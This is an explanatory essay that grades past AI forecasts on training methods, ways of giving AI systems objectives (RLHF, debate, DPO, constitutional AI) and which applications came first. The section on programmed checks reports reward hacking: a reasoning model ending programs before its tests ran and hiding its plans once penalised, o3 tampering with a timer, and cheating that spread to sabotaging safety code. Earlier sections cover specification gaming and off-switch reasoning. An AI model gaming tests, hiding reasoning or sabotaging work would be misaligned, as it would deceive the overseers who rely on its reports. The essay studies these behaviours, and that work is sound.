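Changes within language models have gone further. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Olmo Hybrid, a research model that Lambert lists among his projects for March 2026, replace much of the transformer's attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text, which reduces the computation needed for long passages. The forecast that the pure transformer would last therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023. But these models still learn first by predicting text, so the model type is the only part of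 the paradigm that has changed, and it has changed only partly.

Some training methods now also use specialist models like those Drexler forecast. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe in which developers use RL to train a separate expert model for each field, then train a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek uses it, and he says the latest GPT models do too. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from a stronger teacher ways of reasoning that RL alone did not give it. However, Drexler expected the specialists to be the product, whereas users of these systems see only the single model trained to imitate them.

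### What would settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements will last because the ingredients depend on one another. A model trained with RL but no pretraining earns almost no reward, and a pretrained model produces many solutions too rarely to be useful until RL makes them more common, so credit can't be divided between the two. Evidence could settle the other disagreements, which are about what would happen if developers removed or replaced an ingredient.

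| Possible result | Forecast it would support | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading general system learns from its own experience, with no pretraining on human text | Agents trained by reward | None exists |
| At the largest scale, RL regularly solves problems that the pretrained model fails in thousands of attempts | Agents trained by reward | Small studies disagree |
| With RL held constant, better pretraining keeps bringing large gains on hard tasks | Larger language models | True in the chess experiment, unclear for recent OpenAI models |
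| Leading models lose most of their reasoning ability without code, search or proof checkers | Hybrid systems | Contradicted on competition mathematics, less clear for long tasks |
| A system trained mainly on video outperforms language models at general work, or runs a robot in unfamiliar homes | World models | Not achieved |

The first result would be the most decisive, but only if people agree beforehand on how much human writing the agent may read and when. An agent that taught itself from nothing and then read the whole internet as part of its experience would still have learned from human text. A fair test would also count rewards from a language model as human text.

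## How objectives would be given to AI systems

In reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what earns a reward. A game comes with a score, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is or how well an errand was done. Around 2020, most agents still learned from rewards their designers had written by hand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, wanted machines to remain uncertain about what people want. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted systems to learn the reward from people's choices, and expected that people would need AI to help them judge work that became too hard to judge alone.

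### Rewards written by hand

An agent trained by reward does whatever earns reward, including things its designers never thought to rule out. By April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of behaviour that met the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one experiment, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

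A more careful designer could have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But omitting any condition leaves a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues expected loopholes to matter more as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weak one would miss. They also warned that an agent in the real world might interfere with the reward itself, by taking over the computer that stores it or nudging people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

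Russell called the usual approach, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it, the "standard model". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he called it unworkable as a foundation for further progress because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His clearest example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers gave it the objective of getting clicks, and he argued that it learned to make users' clicks more predictable. Russell forecast that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications.

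### Machines that are unsure what people want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that it should learn about them from what people do. The mathematical version is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and both are scored by the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. The person can also act in ways that teach the robot.

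*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person stop it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explained the result using the example of a robot that could book its owner an expensive hotel room. In a version with simpler numbers than the magazine's, the robot sees a 60% chance that she would love the room, making it worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would resent the cost, making it worth −10.

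| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first and accept a veto | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 4 more than booking, because a well-informed owner vetoes the room exactly when booking it would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, a robot never loses by asking, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by asking, which is why Russell considered uncertainty essential.

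The result is weaker if people make mistakes. If the owner decides correctly with probability q, asking is worth 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4. This is 5 if she is right 90% of the time, but only 2 if she is right 60% of the time, which is no better than booking without asking. With these payoffs, the robot should ask only if the owner is more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. That is sensible for a toddler, but a machine could wrongly reach the same conclusion about an adult.

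In January 2020 many people took the idea seriously. Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that Russell's ideas were "making their way into the minds of the AI community", and that deep learning could put them into practice after more research. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, said that Russell's group had greatly clarified what researchers were aiming at. But the experiments were small. In one laboratory, a robot was learning from demonstrations whether a fork belongs to the left of the plate or at a fixed spot on the table. Russell worried that people behave too irrationally for a machine to work out what they want, and that their preferences keep changing.

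### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot describe or perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability to replace the hand-written reward. A person watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip, and the agent trained on the scores. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

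The reward model turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88% and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. If the model scores two clips at 1.5 and 0.5 and the person picks the first, the error (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 0.31. If the person picks the second, the error is 1.31, so the scores change more. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

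Christiano and colleagues noted that one could see their method as an assistance game in which the person can communicate only by comparing clips. But their agent tried to maximise the predicted score as if it were the true one, and the method gave the finished agent no reason to ask before acting. Uncertainty affected only which clips people compared: the software showed them the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most.

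In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues made reward learning into a research programme at DeepMind. They wanted learned rewards to be a "one-stop solution" to a class of safety problems, including agents that resist shutdown or cheat when nobody is watching. The approach assumed that a model could learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The team did not promise success, and deliberately left aside whose preferences a system should follow.

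By September 2020, training on human feedback was working well for language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on their choices. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Human feedback also led to longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two training methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

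Learned rewards have loopholes too. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it looked to the human judge as if it were grasping it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty when the model drifted away from the version they had started with:

R = r − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, the two probabilities are how likely the new and original models are to write it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1. If a summary scores 2 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write it, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, which leaves 1.7. Suppose a strange summary of 40 tokens scores 3, and the new model is twice as likely as the original to produce each token. It is then about a trillion (2^40) times as likely to write the whole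 summary, so the penalty is 2.8 and only 0.2 is left. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and also discourages it from writing the same thing every time.

The team varied β to see what happened when training was only weakly restrained. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, people began to like them less, and eventually summaries with higher reward model scores tended to be worse.

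### Help for the judges

Comparisons stop working when people can't tell good work from bad, so many of the researchers behind learned rewards treated them as a first step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020) listed three more ambitious methods among the "major contenders": iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Ordinary reward modelling for narrow tasks was also one of the eleven proposals, but Hubinger did not single it out.

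*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to a model. The model learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person can then use the improved model on harder questions. Leike and colleagues proposed a similar idea, recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help a person evaluate the next agent's work.

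In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday, with one system suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the point on which the argument ends, not every fact about both places. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

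Counting prime numbers shows how much a limited judge could check if that claim holds. Suppose one system gives a false total for the primes up to a billion. It must also be wrong about the lower or upper half of the range, so its opponent points to the half with the error and asks for a new count there. After about 30 halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes an extremely long time. They stressed that this was an analogy and that people might not be such reliable judges.

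The first serious difficulty appeared in 2020. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent had no short rebuttal. Later results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one expert argue for one answer brought no significant gain. Debate did not help weaker AI judges in the same way, and adding more of them did not significantly improve their accuracy as a group. Debate may therefore help human overseers, though they still made many mistakes, but the experiment gives little support for using weaker models as judges.

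Neither debate nor amplification became a standard stage of training. Instead, it became standard to use AI to help with judging in a simpler way, by having one model grade another's answers.

### From GPT-3 to an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used the summarisation method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train GPT-3 on almost anything its users asked for. The team hired 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team used RL on 31,000 prompts to raise the model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version.

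The contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When answers were supposed to contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT was a little less toxic when asked to be respectful but no less biased, and it still tended to accept false premises. Contractors who had not produced any of the training data liked it about as much as those who had, which suggests the model had not just learned the tastes of a few people.

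*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* correctly forecast both the direction and the mechanism. A reward model trained on human judgements was central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into popular assistants. But it wasn't the complete solution that Leike and colleagues hoped for, because the reward model could still be wrong. They were also thinking mainly of agents that learned from experience, whereas GPT-3 had already learned a great deal about what people mean before RLHF. After RLHF, it sometimes followed non-English instructions, although its feedback data contained very few of them.

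The question of whose preferences to follow remained unresolved. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most relied on "preferences" instead of defining values, an approach that may reduce complicated moral and cultural ideas to a choice between two options.

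Russell's forecast did less well. Developers did stop trying to write the whole objective for a general assistant by hand, and they learned about preferences from people's choices. But they then trained the model to maximise a fixed reward, which is still the standard model. A chatbot may ask a clarifying question because people rewarded such questions, but the training does not require it to track how unsure it is about what its user wants. Russell set no date, so assistance games could still become important, but developers used a different method.

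### Training without a separate reward model

In 2023 researchers found that they could learn from comparisons without RL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, known as DPO. It starts from the fact that, for any reward and drift penalty, mathematicians can write down the best possible model:

new probability = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to turn the equation round, so that the reward depends on the two probabilities:

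r = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + β × ln Z

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when the preference formula subtracts one reward from the other. A developer can then put the model's probabilities into that formula and train the model to predict people's choices. Suppose the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write the answer that a person preferred, and a tenth as likely to write the one they rejected. With β at 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.1 × (ln 10 + ln 10), or 0.46, and the formula gives a 61% chance that the person would prefer the answer they chose, which further training would raise.

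DPO matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. This supports the forecast that people's choices would provide the objective, but not the assumption that an agent would have to learn from them through RL. DPO also removes the separate reward model, which Leike and colleagues had valued partly because people could examine it to find out what an agent was trying to achieve. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how far a model trained this way might exploit errors in the data, as the summarisation models had done.

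### Written principles

In 2020, few researchers expected that developers could write instructions in ordinary language and have an AI system apply them sensibly. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, associated that hope with Isaac Asimov's science fiction. He recommended precise goals of limited scope instead.

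Five years later Anthropic trained a model largely in the way he had thought unpromising. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements about harm with about ten principles in plain English. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommended an app. They then told it to explain what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite it. The new answer advised against the plan because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this with many prompts and randomly chosen principles, and fine-tuned a model on the final answers.

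In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and the rest of the process worked like RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human judgements of harm. Those earlier models often refused to discuss sensitive topics, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This instruction favoured the new method, though reducing evasion was also a goal of the work.

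"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also argued for written principles because people can easily read a list of ten sentences, whereas nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of human judgements. It argued that a developer of a general AI system always chooses some principles, even if these stay hidden. The researchers had chosen their own in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought more people should help write future ones.

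Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, a list of principles partly based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document that gives reasons for most of its instructions. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which ranks the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Later that year OpenAI described training its reasoning models to recall its safety rules and reason about them before answering.

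If a company publishes a document describing what it wants from its model, people can criticise the document and point to behaviour that violates it. Publishing the document does not ensure that training has worked. When models are used as judges, the objective also depends on how they interpret the text, and Ahmed and colleagues worry that this leaves other people fewer ways to contest the values involved.

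### The return of programmed checks

Training for reasoning models brought back hand-written rewards, now based on known answers and software tests. But tests are specifications too, and they can miss part of what the designer wanted, just as the reward based on a Lego block's height did.

In March 2025 OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned during training to end a program before its tests ran, which the checking software counted as a pass. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat, so a second model that read its reasoning could catch it. When OpenAI penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to hide them and often kept cheating.

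METR found the same kind of behaviour in OpenAI's released o3 model that June. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts, in one case by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. On a larger set of other tasks, it cheated in under 1% of attempts. The difference may be because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating like this followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

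Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to behave badly in other ways. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and in a separate test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other bad behaviour, although it still cheated on the tasks.

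Krakovna and colleagues were therefore right in 2020 that better algorithms would make loopholes more important. Their examples came from simulated robots and video games, but the same problem later appeared in language models that could describe what their users wanted.

### Did GPT-4 make human values easy to specify?

A model that cheats while knowing better is relevant to a debate that began in 2023, when Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had written about a person who asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie gets her out in a way that kills her, because the wish left out nearly everything the person cared about. In his 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this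 a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Barnett distinguished three achievements. An AI system can understand human values well enough to predict what people will approve of. People can have a usable specification of those values, meaning a function that sensibly judges any outcome. And a system can pursue what the specification describes. Barnett's argument was about specification. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions in a form that anyone could read. He argued that a developer could soon ask a similar model whether an outcome was good, and use the answer as the value function that had seemed so hard to write. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected a very intelligent AI to lack understanding of them.

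It would be about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett thought that was a fair standard, because the genie story suggests that the person making the wish already knows everything the wish leaves out.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters at a later step, because a complicated target is harder to get into a system's preferences than a simple one. A system that can predict the target does not thereby prefer it. Soares pointed to the abstract of his earlier paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Hubinger had already named this distinction in 2020. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a system that actually pursued its training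 objective, and inner alignment concerns whether training produces a system that pursues that objective.

These replies barely address Barnett's main point, because he had set aside the question of whether an AI would care. Soares answered it better. He said that the hard part of specifying values was to find something that stays good when a very powerful system optimises for it, and that a person's answers to moral dilemmas don't provide this. Barnett replied that if ordinary people can find such a thing, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares answered that people can't do it directly, though he thought careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing a system at a process for working out what they value. The two therefore disagreed more about how much optimisation a specification must withstand than about GPT-4's abilities.

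Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to telling an AI to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, but it solves little of the problem. Others objected that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning and consider every decision in context. That is an advantage only if the system acts on the model's advice.

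The older texts give each side some support. MIRI's research agenda compared values to pictures of cats, which nobody can define in code but a machine can learn to recognise from examples. Its researchers had therefore never thought that people would have to write out all their values. But Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". Bai and colleagues later got usable judgements about harm from a language model with about ten sentences of instructions. Specifying objectives for everyday cases has therefore been easier than Soares's remark suggests. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early.

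### Evidence that could separate the two sides

When METR questioned o3, the model could say what users intended even though it often did something else, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But it also judged the cheating correctly, so a reward based on its judgment would have penalised the cheating, as Barnett would expect.

A developer could test the specification itself by having a strong model judge whether a second model's work meets the user's intentions, using that judgement as the second model's reward, and gradually training the second model harder. At each stage, experts with plenty of time would check samples without seeing the scores. If their opinion of the work kept improving along with the scores, Barnett's case would be much stronger. If their opinion improved and then worsened, as happened with the summaries, the specification would have failed in the way Soares described.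 So far the evidence from reward models favours Soares, since DeepSeek also had to limit how long it trained R1 with them. But those models gave a quick score, and a strong model that reasons about each case might be harder to exploit.

Testing whether a model acts on its knowledge of what the user wants would require a different experiment. Researchers could have a model describe what the user wants, then give it the same task with a shortcut that earns more reward and good evidence that nobody will check. If more capable models still acted in line with their descriptions, even after heavy training on rewards with loopholes, that would count against the claim that getting a model to pursue a goal is a separate and much harder problem than getting it to understand one. If the gap between their descriptions and their behaviour persisted or grew, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the better case.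 A capable model might behave well only because it recognised the test, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

People in the 2023 discussion also proposed tests. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that no prompt could get to break its rules, without relying on separate input or output filters. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next few models to answer that people should specify their values indirectly, though he admitted that the test would only partly measure the disputed ability.

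## Which applications would come first

A forecaster could foresee how AI systems would learn without foreseeing what people would use them for. Around 2020, much of the money and publicity went to machines that would drive cars, read medical scans or deliver parcels. But chat assistants and programming tools spread fastest. Machine-learning researchers had predicted in large surveys when AI would be able to do many such tasks, which makes it possible to check how much this order surprised them.

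### Cars, scans and robots

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Rodney Brooks, whose own forecasts from 2018 had been far more cautious, wrote in mid-2026 that Tesla's robotaxis all still had a human driver on board or in a car right behind.

| Event | Date Brooks gave | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
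| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo served 5 in 2025 and planned 10 for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks rules it out for 2027 |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever passengers ask | No earlier than 2032 | Brooks treats it as still open |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | Hardly any city has considered it |

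Brooks was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly. Waymo would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to disprove his forecast of when they would reach 50 cities, and it already has trouble where it operates. It pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused hours-long traffic jams across the north side of San Francisco.

His predictions about how the taxis would work were less accurate. They included reserved freeway lanes, garages where cars park themselves with no people around, and city districts closed to human drivers. He reasoned that driverless cars could coordinate if no bad human drivers were nearby. Waymo's cars instead drive in ordinary traffic with help from remote staff, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. The closed district is the only self-driving prediction that he said would come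 true by a certain date, and he now says that date is "in grave danger".

Brooks has also relaxed the 50-city entry to allow remote help, which he did not have in mind in 2018. If he relaxed the 2032 entry the same way, it would look much too pessimistic, because Waymo's passengers can already travel between most addresses in its service areas.

The best-known forecast about a profession came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or possibly ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Hospitals did adopt the technology. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet radiology training programmes offered a record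 1,208 places that year. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but that did not mean people should stop training radiologists, partly because radiologists do much besides read scans.

Businesses were lowering their expectations by the end of 2020. In TechTarget's review of the year, an analyst at Lux Research said that companies had learned a lot from their failures, and Kjell Carlsson of Forrester Research expected many to give up large AI goals for small projects in 2021 or 2022. Both were enthusiastic about language technology. But the review listed only uses for GPT-3 that would help business analysts, which were judging the sentiment of texts, finding their topics and summarising them. It mentioned neither programming nor a general assistant. Brooks did expect conversational agents, but he thought they would reach people through smart speakers.

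Robot makers were demonstrating home delivery at about the same time. Brooks describes a 2019 film by a large American car manufacturer and a humanoid robot company in which a robot gets out of a van and carries a package to a front step. The route was easy, with a wide pavement, one electric scooter in the way and three steps. Seven years later, he thinks even that scene is not much closer to everyday use. The food-delivery robots now on some streets need someone to load them, the customer to unload them and a remote operator to take over when something goes wrong.

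### What people took up

Chat assistants reached a mass public within months of ChatGPT's release, and by Kokotajlo's count they now have billions of regular users. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that people were using AI in 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is a small share but came only three years after ChatGPT. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion.

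Programmers took to AI especially quickly. In a 2025 survey of software developers by the website Stack Overflow, 51% of professionals said they used AI tools every day. Robotaxis are used far less widely. Waymo's only real competitor in the United States, Zoox, covered small parts of two cities in 2025, and Brooks writes that its service is still not really available to the public.

### What researchers had expected

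*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied were 21% of those contacted. For each of 32 milestones, between 24 and 52 respondents estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

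The researchers also forecast when whole jobs would be automated. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, at working in a shop by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. They expected their own job, AI research, to be the last of the four to be automated, in 80 to 124 years depending on where they had studied. AI now does part of the work of AI research, but nearly all trucks still have drivers.

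In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues analysed 296 researchers' answers to a similar survey, run in late 2019, a few months before GPT-3. They asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". This is easier to check than feasibility and should produce later dates, since a task can be feasible for years before anyone does it. Even so, the dates for 13 of the 18 milestones included in both surveys were earlier than in 2016. The date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, became 29 years earlier.

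Zhang and colleagues think progress with transformers may explain the new date for the novel. If so, some researchers noticed the importance of language models before GPT-3. The evidence that opinion had changed overall is mixed, because the difference was significant in one of their statistical tests but not in another. They also found that researchers who expected human-level AI sooner did not expect the milestones any sooner, which suggests that few had a consistent picture of the future.

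AI Impacts, a research project led by Grace, repeated the 2016 survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions and got 738 responses. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team had changed many of the questions, turning the 2016 high-school history essay, for example, into a 10-page essay for a college class. The 2016 and 2022 surveys are therefore the better pair to compare. The table gives the year by which researchers thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached. The 2016 dates are averages from Grace and colleagues, and most of the other figures come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander graded both surveys in 2023.

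| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Handle phone banking as well as people do | 2024 | 2027 | Not met by 2023 |
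| Prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2059 | 2037 | Met in 2026, on problems people had posed |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Outperform professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2027 | Met in 2020, but disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | 2025 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2024 | Not met by 2023 |
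| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | Not met by 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2027 | Not met by 2023 |

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 answers. By his count, researchers were too early on six milestones and too late on six. He was especially struck by the history essay, which he says they had expected in 2023, the year AI managed it. However, this success depends on how one combines the answers. Alexander used the median forecast, whereas Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and got 2026 for the essay. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers in another way and got 2033 for the Atari milestone, eight years later than the original figure. An error of two or three years on one milestone may therefore be due more to the averaging method than to the researchers' judgment.

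The errors in the 2022 survey are too large to explain that way. Nine milestones had already been reached or soon would be, and the median forecast was too late for all nine. For eight of them, researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so early. They expected a program to play poker at championship level in 2027, though one had beaten top professionals in 2019. About three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT met five more milestones, which researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

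Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. They would say that something hard but possible is about six years away, whether asked in 2016 or 2022. The figures partly support him. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if people had simply repeated the same number. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because six or seven years happened to be about right for several language tasks.

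He also compared the order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks with the order in which it did. The correlation was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, so knowing the field well evidently gave researchers very little idea of which applications would come first. In both surveys, the milestone they expected soonest was beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done in 2023.

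### Did language run ahead and games fall behind?

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that language and programming had advanced faster than researchers forecast in 2016, and games and robotics more slowly. Most of the language tasks in the table fit this pattern. AI could write simple programs and the history essay three years earlier than the average forecasts reported by Grace and colleagues, and could answer open-ended questions four years earlier.

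Phone banking consists almost entirely of conversation, yet AI had not matched human operators by 2023, when other language tasks were already well ahead of the forecasts. The milestone requires a system to handle many unusual requests without annoying customers more than a person would, so it tests reliability as well as fluency.

The pattern is weakest for games. The poker program arrived about on time. Zhang and colleagues also count the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, by DeepMind's Agent57. That was five years before the date forecast in 2016, and only about six months after researchers in the 2019 survey had predicted 2024. Alexander still marked it as unmet in 2023, possibly because the milestone requires AI to win at "all Atari games" and the test that Agent57 passed covers only 57.

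Angry Birds and StarCraft did lag in 2023, but perhaps for lack of effort, so the lag is weak evidence of how hard they were for AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Angry Birds may have been feasible already. No large company had tried hard to win the contest, and the teams that did try were usually academic ones with much less computing power. The organisers disagreed and thought deep learning was poorly suited to the game. In StarCraft, AlphaStar had come close to beating the very best players. Since then, language models have finished nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

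Robots have indeed lagged. AI had not folded laundry well enough by 2023, a year after the date forecast in 2016, and in mid-2026 Brooks still knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks of caring for an elderly person.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In 2016 researchers thought AI would need until 2059 to prove theorems good enough for a top journal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in 2026. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Researchers were therefore still too slow to expect this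 success in written reasoning less than two years before it happened, even though o1 was already available.

### Forecasting contests

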